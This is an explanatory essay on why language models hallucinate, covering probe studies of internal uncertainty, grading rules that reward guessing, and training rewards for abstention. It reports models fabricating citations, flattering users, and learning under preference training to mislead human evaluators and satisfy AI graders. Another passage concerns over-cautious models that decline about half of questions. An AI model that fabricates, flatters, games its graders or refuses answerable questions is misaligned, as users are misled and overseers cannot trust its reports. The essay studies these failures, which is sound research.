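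Measurements inside AI companies suggest how much this could matter. Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's chart, for the same success rate, are 41 times longer than the Google figure and 33 times longer than the OpenAI one. If the companies' task lengths reflect staff who know the work well, familiarity could account for a factor of ten. Naam's main explanation, that real work is messier than a benchmark, would then account for the remaining factor of three or four. Better notes might reduce both factors, since real work is messy partly because agents lack information that experienced staff already have.

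## Can a language model tell when it does not know?

Missing information does less harm if a model can tell that it is missing. The model could then ask, search or abstain, just as a new associate who doesn't know a client's history can ask a partner. OpenAI's proposal to reward abstention depends on models being able to tell when they don't know something, and Ackermann and Emanuilov deny that transformers can do this.

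### The case against self-knowledge

Their argument has four steps:

1. A transformer learns which tokens occur together, and nothing about the things the tokens refer to. It stores "Socrates" close to "Athens" because the two words often appear in the same texts.
2. A transformer always has to produce another token. Nothing in the design allows it to hold back.
3. Where the training text is thin, the model gets only a weak signal about what should come next. The signal is equally weak whether a fact is rare or doesn't exist, so nothing inside the model corresponds to "I don't know".
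4. Writing "I don't know" is therefore just another pattern of text. The model produces it when a prompt resembles earlier prompts that received that reply, and otherwise invents something.

Ackermann and Emanuilov consider it a category error to say that a transformer knows, believes or doubts anything, because associations among words are not a picture of the world. This objection is mostly philosophical, and the incentive explanation can survive even if it is correct. A smoke detector is useful without any concept of fire because smoke and fire usually occur together. Similarly, training a model to abstain requires only some internal quantity that tends to differ between right and wrong answers.

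The other steps are testable claims about how models work. The second is true but barely supports the argument, since "I found no case" is also a string of tokens. The third matters most, but it weakens the argument considerably. If rare and nonexistent facts both produce a weak signal, that signal predicts errors, and a model could learn to abstain whenever it gets one. It would then leave out some real but obscure cases along with the invented ones. Their experiment with an outside check doesn't show whether a model can tell when it does not know, because such a check should help either way.

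### Reading a signal from inside a model

Researchers look for such a signal with a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of a model's answer from the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute. They ask the model thousands of questions, record the activation vector *h* at a chosen layer and token, and label each answer right or wrong. They then fit a weight vector *w* and a constant *b*, without changing the model, so that *w·h* + *b* is high for right answers and low for wrong ones. They test the probe on new questions.

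The usual score for a probe is its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

Evidence that language models have some signal of when they do not know predates the dispute with OpenAI. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had Anthropic models answer questions and then estimate the probability that each answer was true. When the prompt included a few examples, the estimates were well calibrated, and larger models were better at telling their right answers from wrong ones.

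They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. After training only on trivia, the models could partly predict which mathematics and coding questions they would get right, although their probabilities were poorly calibrated there. Their estimates also rose when the prompt included a document that helped with the question, even though they had trained only on bare questions. This suggests they had learned more than which wordings tend to go with failure. To check whether the models had just learned which questions are hard for any model, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability with different training text. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's.

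Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found a stronger signal by probing the tokens that contain the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. These are their AUROC scores for a small open model, Mistral 7B Instruct:

| Signal | Trivia | Pronoun references | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
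| Lowest token score in the response | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Probe on the last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe on the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The probes had an advantage because they had trained on labeled answers to the same kind of question. Even so, the activations clearly contained information that was missing from the model's own verdict. The trademark lawyer's AI reviews relied on something like the first row.

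Orgad and colleagues then sampled 30 answers to each question and let the probe pick one. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points on some types of question, where the model usually answered wrongly or gave inconsistent answers. The model could produce the right answer, and the probe could identify it from the model's activations, but the model usually gave a different one. They suggest that training a model to predict likely text may override whatever tendency it has to produce true text.

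The signal is strong right after the question, fades as the model writes, and peaks at the answer. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026), which examines 12 models, offers the explanation that part of the signal comes from the question and part from the generated answer. In the landlord memo, the second part would appear only after the model had written *Harrow*. That is too late for a model that answers without drafting, but a model that drafts first could still delete the citation.

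### Known and unknown names

A probe can find a signal that the model never uses. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) changed the activations and observed the effects to test whether models use such a signal. They used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features, only a few of which are active at a time.

Researchers asked Google's small Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. In all four categories, one feature inside the model was active almost exclusively on known names, and another on unknown ones. The "unknown" feature also responded to altered titles such as "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

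The researchers found the "known" and "unknown" features in the base model, before any training to refuse. The smaller chat model refused nearly every question when they strengthened the "unknown" feature. When they strengthened the "known" feature instead, the model made up facts about a nonexistent basketball player it had previously declined to discuss.

This is good evidence against the third step of Ackermann and Emanuilov's argument. Pretraining alone produced an internal sign of unfamiliarity, and post-training apparently connected it to refusals. A model that wasn't trained on someone's birthday can't identify the right date, but it may be able to detect that it has no date to recall, which is enough for it to abstain.

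### How a familiar name switches off the refusal

Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, has a similar mechanism. When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, it works roughly like this:

1. The chat format activates "can't answer" features, so the model starts out inclined to refuse.
2. The presence of a name activates "unknown name" features, which add to that inclination.
3. The model recognizes Michael Jordan, which activates "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the first two groups.
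4. With the refusal suppressed, other features supply the answer, "Basketball".

If the user asks about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, the third step doesn't happen. The model apologizes and says it can't find a record of a sports figure by that name.

The third step is the weak point, because a model can recognize a name without having the requested fact about the person. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku gave the title of a famous image recognition paper he didn't write. The familiar name had weakly activated the "known" features, which held back the refusal, and the model then produced a plausible title. Artificially suppressing those features eventually brought the refusal back. When asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, Haiku replied that it couldn't confidently name a paper.

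These features are only part of the mechanism. The artificial changes had to be much larger than the features' normal activity, and activating the "unknown name" features didn't make Haiku refuse the question about Jordan.

*Harrow* may have come about in a similar way, though this is a guess. Landlord and tenant law is a familiar subject, so a question about it could suppress the refusal even if the model can't recall any relevant case. Further training might make the refusal depend on the specific fact as well as the subject, but that training would need a signal that distinguishes facts the model has learned from ones that only seem to fit.

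### Errors that look like knowledge

That signal is very weak for some errors. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that activations mainly show whether a model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. A model that has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston may guess that she was born in Portland. It may also state that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, because so much text mentions the two together. The model recalls this false association much as it would recall a fact.

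To separate guesses from false associations, they blocked the model's attention to the person's name and measured how much its predictions changed. An error counted as a false association if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. For Llama 3 8B, a small open model, the best probe distinguished guesses from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but its AUROC for false associations was only 0.69. The probability of the answer was no better than chance at detecting false associations, with an AUROC of 0.49.

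Orgad and colleagues had seen a similar pattern across four models. Their probes recognized questions that drew many different answers with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions where the model kept giving the same wrong answer.

Cheang and colleagues also trained the model to refuse, using 1,000 guesses as examples of when to refuse and 1,000 correct answers as examples of when to answer. On new questions, it refused 82% of those where it would have guessed. But it refused only 28% of those where it would have given a false association, about as often as it refused those it would have answered correctly (29.5%). Training on false associations instead of guesses didn't help much, as the model then refused only 33% of them.

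False associations were more common for popular subjects. In the most popular group, the model answered 52% of questions correctly, guessed wrongly on 34% and gave false associations on 14%. If the refusal rates from the first training run applied to this group, wrong answers would fall from 48 to about 16 per 100 questions, and correct answers from 52 to about 37. So the model can learn when to abstain much better than Ackermann and Emanuilov allow, but it also refuses some questions it would have answered correctly, and most of the remaining errors are false associations.

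### Having the facts and not using them

Models can also give a wrong answer when they have all the facts they need. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that fits both, then adds a fact that rules one of them out. For example, a physicist who did not formulate special relativity could be Enrico Fermi but not Albert Einstein. The researchers also asked about the deciding fact separately for each scientist.

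With little thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the wrong scientist in 23.9% of cases. In 61% of those errors, it had answered both of the separate questions correctly. With more thinking, its error rate fell to 6.2%, and when the prompt included both scientists' profiles, it made almost no errors at either setting. More thinking didn't help Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose error rate went from 2.5% to 3.2%.

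Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to associations common in the training text, but couldn't inspect that text. Every model made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, so a simple preference for famous names doesn't explain the errors.

Existing detectors were poor at catching these errors. On answers by Llama 3.1 8B, methods that read activations had AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.66, and methods based on uncertainty did worse. A checker that compared the answer with both full profiles reached 0.987, but it was given the deciding facts. This is another type of error that better self-knowledge might not prevent, because the model doesn't lack the knowledge. But the study excludes by design fabrication caused by missing facts, so it has little bearing on *Harrow*.

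### Probes on new subjects

A probe that works on trivia questions may not work on legal ones. Orgad and colleagues found that their probes transferred reasonably well between tasks that needed similar skills, such as two tests of factual recall. When transferred between most other tasks, the probes did no better than a method that uses only the model's output scores.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple statements could tell true from false almost perfectly from the fourth layer on. But when the statements contained "not", the probes from layers 4 to 10 got almost all of them backwards. These probes had presumably learned to detect whether the words belonged together, which adding "not" doesn't change. We would expect this result if models stored only associations. Probes from the middle layers handled the negated statements well, however,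 so the later activations contain something closer to truth.

The choice of training examples matters too. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on Llama 3.3 70B scored above 0.95 on the kind of statement they were trained on. A probe trained on one particular kind of lying scored about 0.28, well below chance, on other kinds of true and false statements. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on all of them.

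Poor transfer is therefore weak evidence that the signal is absent, since a narrow probe can miss a signal that a broader one finds. It is a much better reason to distrust commercial detectors outside the subjects they were tested on, as *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) also warns, and to train a detector for legal citations on legal citations.

### How many correct answers would a cautious model lose?

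A model can be well calibrated and still not know when to abstain. If it is right 60% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 60%, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) argues that models are much better at calibration than at discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. In the studies it reviews, AUROCs for discrimination on realistic factual questions are mostly between 0.70 and 0.85.

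In one simulation, a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 gets 25% of its answers wrong. To reduce the errors to 5% of the answers it still gives, the model has to withhold 52% of its correct answers. Out of 100 answers, the user would get about 38, of which 36 would be right. With an AUROC of 0.85, the model loses about 28% of its correct answers, and the loss becomes negligible only at 0.95 or above. The exact numbers depend on the simulation, and some of the AUROCs come from models as old as GPT-4. But the trade-off helps explain why a developer might prefer a model that guesses, even if the model has a useful signal of when it is wrong.

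Yona and colleagues propose that models express doubt in their answers instead of choosing between answering and abstaining. A legal memo could cite a case and note that the model is unsure the case exists. The lawyer then keeps a possible lead and knows what to check. For this to work, the wording has to match the model's internal confidence, which the researchers measure by how likely the model is to contradict itself if asked again. In principle, a model can learn to match its wording to its confidence without knowing what is true.

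Current language models are not good at telling when they do not know something. They tend to sound confident even when their repeated answers conflict. When Ferrando and colleagues asked a Gemma model whether it was sure it knew an unfamiliar name, it was more likely to answer "yes" than "no". Post-training can also worsen a base model's calibration.

Teaching a model to express doubt is hard because the right answer to "do you know this?" depends on what the model has learned. A training example that pairs a question with "I don't know" becomes wrong once the model learns the fact, and then teaches it to express doubt about something it knows. A model might also learn to hedge whenever a prompt contains a rare name, without using its internal signal. That would be the kind of imitation Ackermann and Emanuilov describe, and researchers have to look inside the model to rule it out.

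### Which errors could a model avoid?

The easiest errors to avoid are guesses about unfamiliar people, cases or events. The signal for these exists before post-training, and refusal training can use it. *Harrow* is probably such a guess, unless a strong association led the model to that name. If so, rewarding abstention should make such citations rarer, though the model would also omit some real but obscure cases. Most of this evidence comes from small open models, because researchers usually can't see the activations of commercial ones. The exact trade-off in a current assistant is therefore unknown.

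A model has more trouble recognizing that it doesn't know a detail when the subject is familiar, as in the Karpathy example. Before the model answers, this familiarity wrongly suggests that it knows the detail, but the signal at the answer itself may still reveal the error if the model checks a draft. When a model has the facts but fails to combine them, asking about each fact separately could expose the contradiction, and more thinking often prevents the error.

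A language model mostly cannot tell when an association it has learned is false. For example, if texts other than the decision often mention a famous case alongside the wrong rule, the model may recall that rule as readily as a true one and misdescribe the holding. Rewarding the model for abstaining would do little to prevent this, but giving it the text of the decision might.

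## How do training and testing come to reward plausible answers?

Whether a model acts on its internal signal that it is guessing depends partly on how much training rewarded it for withholding an answer, and on which version its developer chose to release. According to the incentive explanation, training usually gave no reward for withholding an answer.

### When does a guess pay?

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −*L* for an error. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns it an average of *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* points, and abstaining earns it 0. Answering therefore pays only when

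*p* > *L*/(1 + *L*)

| Penalty for an error (*L*) | Answering pays if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1/4 | 20% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

Older versions of the SAT, the American college admission test, deducted a quarter of a point for an error on questions with five options. A blind guess was right 20% of the time, so on average it gained nothing. Kalai and colleagues show that a test can create the same incentive as a penalty of *L* points without negative marks, by giving 0 for an error and partial credit of *L*/(1 + *L*) for an abstention.

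Binary grading sets *L* to zero, so any chance of being right is worth taking. If the list of plausible answers is finite and the grader will accept at least one, at least one has a nonzero chance of being accepted, and giving it has a higher expected score than abstaining. OpenAI gives the example of guessing a stranger's birthday, which has a 1-in-365 chance of succeeding. Over 1,000 such questions, a model that always guesses earns about three points and states about 997 falsehoods, but it still ranks above a model that admits it doesn't know.

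The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on how the model is used. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up meaning for an acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for an elevator. If a false citation does a lawyer 20 times as much harm as a correct one does good, the model should cite a case only when the citation has a more than 95% chance of being correct.

### Nine benchmarks out of ten

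Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards in June 2025. Nine mark each answer as either right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The nine include multiple-choice tests such as MMLU-Pro and GPQA, the expert-written questions of Humanity's Last Exam, and SWE-bench, where a program tests whether the model has fixed a software bug. On SWE-bench, a model that admits the bug was too hard gets the same score as one that submits a broken fix.

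The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real user requests on a scale from 1 to 10. Its instructions assign a 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem, and a 5 or 6 to a fair reply with errors or hallucinations. An abstention can therefore earn some credit, but probably less than a decent reply with an invented fact. Model graders also sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics, which adds to the incentive to bluff at length.

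Ten benchmarks is a small sample, and Kalai and colleagues chose them for their influence. Some less prominent tests include questions to which "I don't know" is the correct answer, such as who committed a crime when the text gives no evidence.

Kalai and colleagues use a simple remedy for hallucination to show how such grading affects what developers keep. A model answers each question twice and abstains if its answers conflict. They tried this on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The shares of wrong answers below follow from the scores they report.

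| Model | Right, without and with the remedy | Wrong, without and with the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% |

With the remedy, every model lost some right answers but far more wrong ones. Most lawyers would accept that trade, but a developer who ranks versions by accuracy would reject the remedy in all four cases.

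Adding a separate hallucination test doesn't solve this, because a model that stops guessing loses points on nearly all the other tests. OpenAI's preprint contrasts the problem with the habit of starting replies with "Certainly", which one test is enough to fix because dropping the word doesn't lower scores on other tests.

Some scoring has changed since the survey. The Intelligence Index, a ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis, now gives 15% of its weight to AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall. According to Raschka, 10% is for accuracy and 5% is for not hallucinating. The 5% has more influence than its size suggests, because it counts only the questions that the model failed to get right. If a model gets 60% of the questions right and answers a quarter of the rest wrongly, a guess raises its index only if the guess has more than roughly a 65% chance of being right. But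 the other 85% of the index includes coding and science tasks that require working results, and admitting failure on those presumably scores nothing.

### Two models on SimpleQA

OpenAI's main example compares two of its own small models on SimpleQA. Kalai and colleagues later repeated the comparison, first with the questions alone and then with an instruction telling the model that errors carried no penalty, so it should always make its best guess.

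| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's figures, 2025 | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| Later run, plain questions | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| Later run, told to guess | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

In the 2025 comparison, o4-mini is two percentage points more accurate than the other model but gives almost three times as many wrong answers. If a correct answer earns one point, deducting more than about 0.04 points for each wrong answer would reverse their ranking.

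The last two rows are more informative because they show how much of the difference came from willingness to guess. When told to guess, GPT-5-mini scored higher than o4-mini. It had scored lower without that instruction because it declined to answer more often, not because it knew less.

GPT-5-mini also abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong. Of the plain questions it chose to answer, it got about 43% right. Telling it to guess added 5.8 percentage points of right answers and 55.9 points of wrong ones, so only about 9% of the answers it had been withholding were right. This is hard to reconcile with Ackermann and Emanuilov's claim that a model can't tell when "I don't know" is appropriate. It also means that a model can look worse on a leaderboard because it is fairly good at abstaining.

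### What human raters reward

Preference training relies on a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score *r*. In the usual method, the predicted probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

1/(1 + *e*^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

The reward model learns only from people's choices, so it can't distinguish an answer that raters checked from one that they merely liked.

Suppose raters compare two versions of the landlord memo, one that cites *Harrow* and one that admits to finding no case. They look up the citation 20% of the time and always reject the memo that contains it when they do. Otherwise, they choose that memo 80% of the time because it looks more complete. The memo with the false citation then wins 64% of the comparisons, and the reward model learns to score it higher. Raters would have to look up more than 37.5% of such citations for the honest memo to win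 more often. That is a lot of checking for someone comparing hundreds of answers, and many claims take longer to verify than a case name.

The classic evidence that people reward the wrong things concerns sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions when a user challenged its answer and asked whether it was sure.

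"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" looked for a cause in 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared. Agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. The paper also tested how a reward model from Anthropic scored replies to users who believed something false. The model scored a well-written reply that endorsed the false belief higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. For the hardest misconceptions, it scored the false reply higher almost half of the time even when the correction came with a helpful explanation. Preference training can't be the only cause, however, because some of the sycophancy was present before that stage began.

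Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the incentive explanation more directly. They used preference training on two tasks: answering questions about long passages and writing programs. People had three to ten minutes to judge whether each answer was correct. They accepted more answers after the models were trained this way, but the answers were no more likely to be correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading task and 18 on programming.

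Nobody had asked the models to deceive anyone, but on the reading task they learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and on the programming task they wrote faulty programs that still passed the tests people thought to try. More time would have helped the evaluators, but a partner skimming an associate's memo between meetings may not have ten minutes either.

Developers now use language models for much of this grading. That makes thorough checking cheaper but doesn't guarantee it. The AI judge that the Center for AI Safety tried on freelance projects passed almost three times as many of GPT-5.5's submissions as people did. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi writes that the newest OpenAI model seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. This is one user's impression, but we would expect such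 behavior from a model trained against AI graders.

### GPT-4 before and after post-training

OpenAI's preprint also reprints two plots of GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after. Before it, the probability that the model gave to an option closely matched how often options with that probability were correct. The average gap between the two grew from 0.007 to 0.074 after reinforcement learning, according to the 2023 GPT-4 technical report.

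Reinforcement learning can make a model overconfident even if no rater prefers confident answers. Suppose the model gives the four options accurate probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. If it picks options at those rates, it is right 30% of the time (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1²). If it always picks the first option, it is right 40% of the time. A reward for correct answers therefore pushes the first option's probability toward 100%, and the probabilities stop matching the model's chance of being right.

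The information may not be lost. Kadavath and colleagues largely restored the calibration of Anthropic's preference-trained models by dividing all the logits by the same constant, which makes the probabilities less extreme. This suggests that the training had mostly exaggerated the models' confidence rather than changed the order of the options. The plots show probabilities for the letters A to D in one model from 2023, so they are only indirect evidence about whether a current assistant would admit that it found no case.

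### When a program gives the reward

Training with verifiable rewards does not rely on a rater who can be fooled, but in its simplest form it still marks answers only as right or wrong, as binary tests do, and it uses those marks to update the model's weights.

In one common method, the model writes several answers to each problem, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0. If one of 16 answers is right, 14 are wrong and one admits that the model can't solve the problem, the average score is 1/16. Training then makes the right answer more likely, even if it was a lucky guess, and makes the admission less likely by the same amount as each wrong answer. If none of the answers is right, they all score 0 and nothing changes. This scoring therefore never makes the model more likely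 to admit that it can't solve a problem.

Training problems also usually have solutions, so abstaining is rarely the correct response during training. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) altered mathematics problems to make them unsolvable, for example by removing a necessary quantity. Standard reinforcement training reduced models' refusal rate by more than 80%. Much of this loss was reversed when unsolvable problems made up 10% of the training data.

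*AbstentionBench*, by Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), covers a wider range of questions. Its 20 datasets contain questions that a model shouldn't answer outright because the answer is unknown, the question rests on a false premise or essential details are missing. The researchers tested 20 models and found that training for reasoning made models 24% worse at abstaining on average, and worse even in mathematics and science, which such training focuses on.

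Later results are mixed. HalluHard, a benchmark of conversations about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, counts false claims rather than abstentions. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that reasoning generally reduced hallucinations, but DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary one. Models that reasoned for longer also wrote longer answers with more claims, which gave them more chances to be wrong.

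Reasoning training doesn't have to make a model less cautious, though. Both models in OpenAI's SimpleQA comparison are reasoning models, but one abstained on 52% of the questions and the other on 1%. The reward and the problems used in training probably affect caution more than learning to reason does.

### Do models that know more guess less?

Wrong answers depend on more than missing knowledge, since models with equal knowledge can make very different numbers of errors. *KGHaluBench* (2026) asks models to describe people, places and other entities. Two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, each described 38.8% of them correctly, but Llama hallucinated on 30% of the questions and Gemma on 58.7%. Gemma hallucinated more because it hardly ever abstained, whereas Llama abstained on most of the remaining questions.

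*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) measures the same thing on professional knowledge, using 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. Models answer without tools and are told to answer only if they are confident. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is the scoring rule above with *L* = 1. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get fully right.

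When the test came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. A model that abstained on every question would have come fourth. The later results below are from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 version that leaves out questions most models had learned to answer. Several of the figures are calculated from the published scores using the formulas above, and rounding affects the totals.

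| Model | Version of the test | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October 2026 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

Fable 5.1 answers the most questions correctly in the October test, but Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest overall score, 54 to Fable's 46. Per 100 questions, Fable gives nine more right answers than Gemini and 17 more wrong ones. Fable would rank first only if the test deducted less than about half a point for each wrong answer. Someone who wants leads to follow up might reasonably prefer Fable, but Gemini is the better choice for someone who won't check the answers.

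In successive versions of Gemini, knowledge and caution changed separately. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Gemini 3 Pro knew considerably more than Gemini 2.5 Pro but had the same hallucination rate, 88%. The rate then fell by 38 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Artificial Analysis lists Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy as 55%, almost the same as Gemini 3 Pro's 56%.

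A model can be cautious without having much knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* reports that the lowest hallucination rate on the earlier version of the test, 1%, belonged to a very small model called MiniCPM5-1B. OpenAI uses questions in Māori to explain how this can happen. A small model with no knowledge of Māori can answer "I don't know", while a model with some knowledge has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

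Caution can also make models tiresome to work with. In *KGHaluBench*, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined to answer about half of the questions.

### Other explanations for the differences

These comparisons support the incentive explanation, but they are correlations across models that differ in size, training text and much else. Google hasn't said what it changed between Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. It may have changed a reward, but it could also have added examples of refusals or improved the model's ability to recognize its own errors.

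The hallucination rate is also hard to compare across models because it covers only the questions a model didn't get right. Those were 32% of the questions for Fable 5.1, whose rate was 69%, and 61% of an easier set for GPT-5, whose rate was 81%. As a model learns more, the questions it still misses may increasingly be ones where it has learned something false. It would then answer them wrongly even if it followed the instruction to abstain when unsure. Some wrong answers that look like guesses are probably errors of this kind.

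The wide variation in hallucination rates between developers counts against the benchmark part of this explanation. Developers compete on much the same leaderboards, yet in October the rates ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 69% for Fable 5.1, and the companies behind both models are near the top of the rankings. Binary grading evidently doesn't force developers to release models that guess. The rewards each company uses in training may matter more, but outsiders can't see them.

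Base models hallucinate too, so incentives can explain only why the errors persist. Post-training can also reduce some errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, according to OpenAI's preprint. Gekhman and colleagues (2024), cited there, found that training a model on facts it didn't already know can at first reduce hallucinations and later increase them. That increase comes from imitating correct examples, without any reward for guessing, so a model that hallucinates more after post-training hasn't necessarily learned that guessing is rewarded. To test whether the reward is responsible, researchers have to change only the reward on a single model.

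## What happens when the reward changes and the architecture does not?

Researchers can change the reward in a test, where it affects only how a finished model answers, or in training, where it changes the model's weights. Kalai and colleagues tried the first option, which requires no retraining. They propose "open rubrics", which state the scoring rule in the prompt so that a model can take the penalty for an error into account.

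### Putting the price of an error in the prompt

Kalai and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the SimpleQA questions with and without a stated rubric. They also asked whether open rubrics would give developers a reason to adopt a consistency check, in which a model answers twice and abstains if it judges that the answers conflict.

Under ordinary scoring, the check had lowered every model's score, because it withheld some right answers along with the wrong ones.

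| Model | No rubric, errors cost 0: without and with the check | Rubric stated, errors cost 0 | Rubric stated, errors cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.71, 0.73 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.46, 0.47 | 0.14, 0.17 |

When errors lose a point, the check helps every model, whether or not the prompt mentions the penalty. Without that mention, it still raised Gemini's score from 0.43 to 0.52. Stating the rubric matters more when errors aren't penalized. In that case, the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, which is part of the reason the check no longer lowers any score.

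Stating the rubric in the prompt also changed the models' answers. With a one-point penalty and no check, GPT-5 scored 0.05 when the prompt left out the penalty and 0.18 when the prompt stated it. Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22. The models almost always abstained more as the stated penalty rose.

They didn't abstain nearly enough, though. When a wrong answer lost 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. At the 3-point penalty, answering was worthwhile only above a 75% chance of being right, but the negative scores mean that the models were right on less than 75% of the questions they answered. They either overestimated their chances or answered even when their confidence was too low. The check raised their scores at these penalties too, using only the model's own answers and judgment, so the models already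 had some of the ability they needed to abstain more often.

*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) found even less response to stated penalties. The study tested 11 models on 1,273 medical exam questions with "I don't know" as an extra option. No model ever chose it, although the models got 6% to 36% of the questions wrong and the penalty reached 100 points. At that penalty, even a model that gets only 6% wrong averages about −5 points per question. There was some caution on harder science questions, where GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 5% to 21%. Several of these models are now old, but the results suggest that a prompt can't reliably undo what training has rewarded.

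### Giving abstention its own reward

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, changed the reward in training. They used two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and rewarded each answer as follows:

- +1 if it is correct
- 0 if it is an abstention
- −1 if it is wrong

For comparison, they trained the same models with a binary reward, which gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". These are the results on CRAG, a set of factual questions, when the models had no documents to consult:

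| Model | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None added | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| | Binary reward | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0% |
| | Three-valued reward | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None added | 30.6% | 48.1% | 21.3% |
| | Binary reward | 35.3% | 64.5% | 0.2% |
| | Three-valued reward | 24.9% | 8.7% | 66.4% |

This comparison is close to the ideal test of the incentive explanation, because the two trained versions of each model differ only in the reward. The binary reward eliminated abstention and made wrong answers more common than before. Raising the reward for abstaining from −1 to 0 cut Llama's wrong answers from 57% to 16%.

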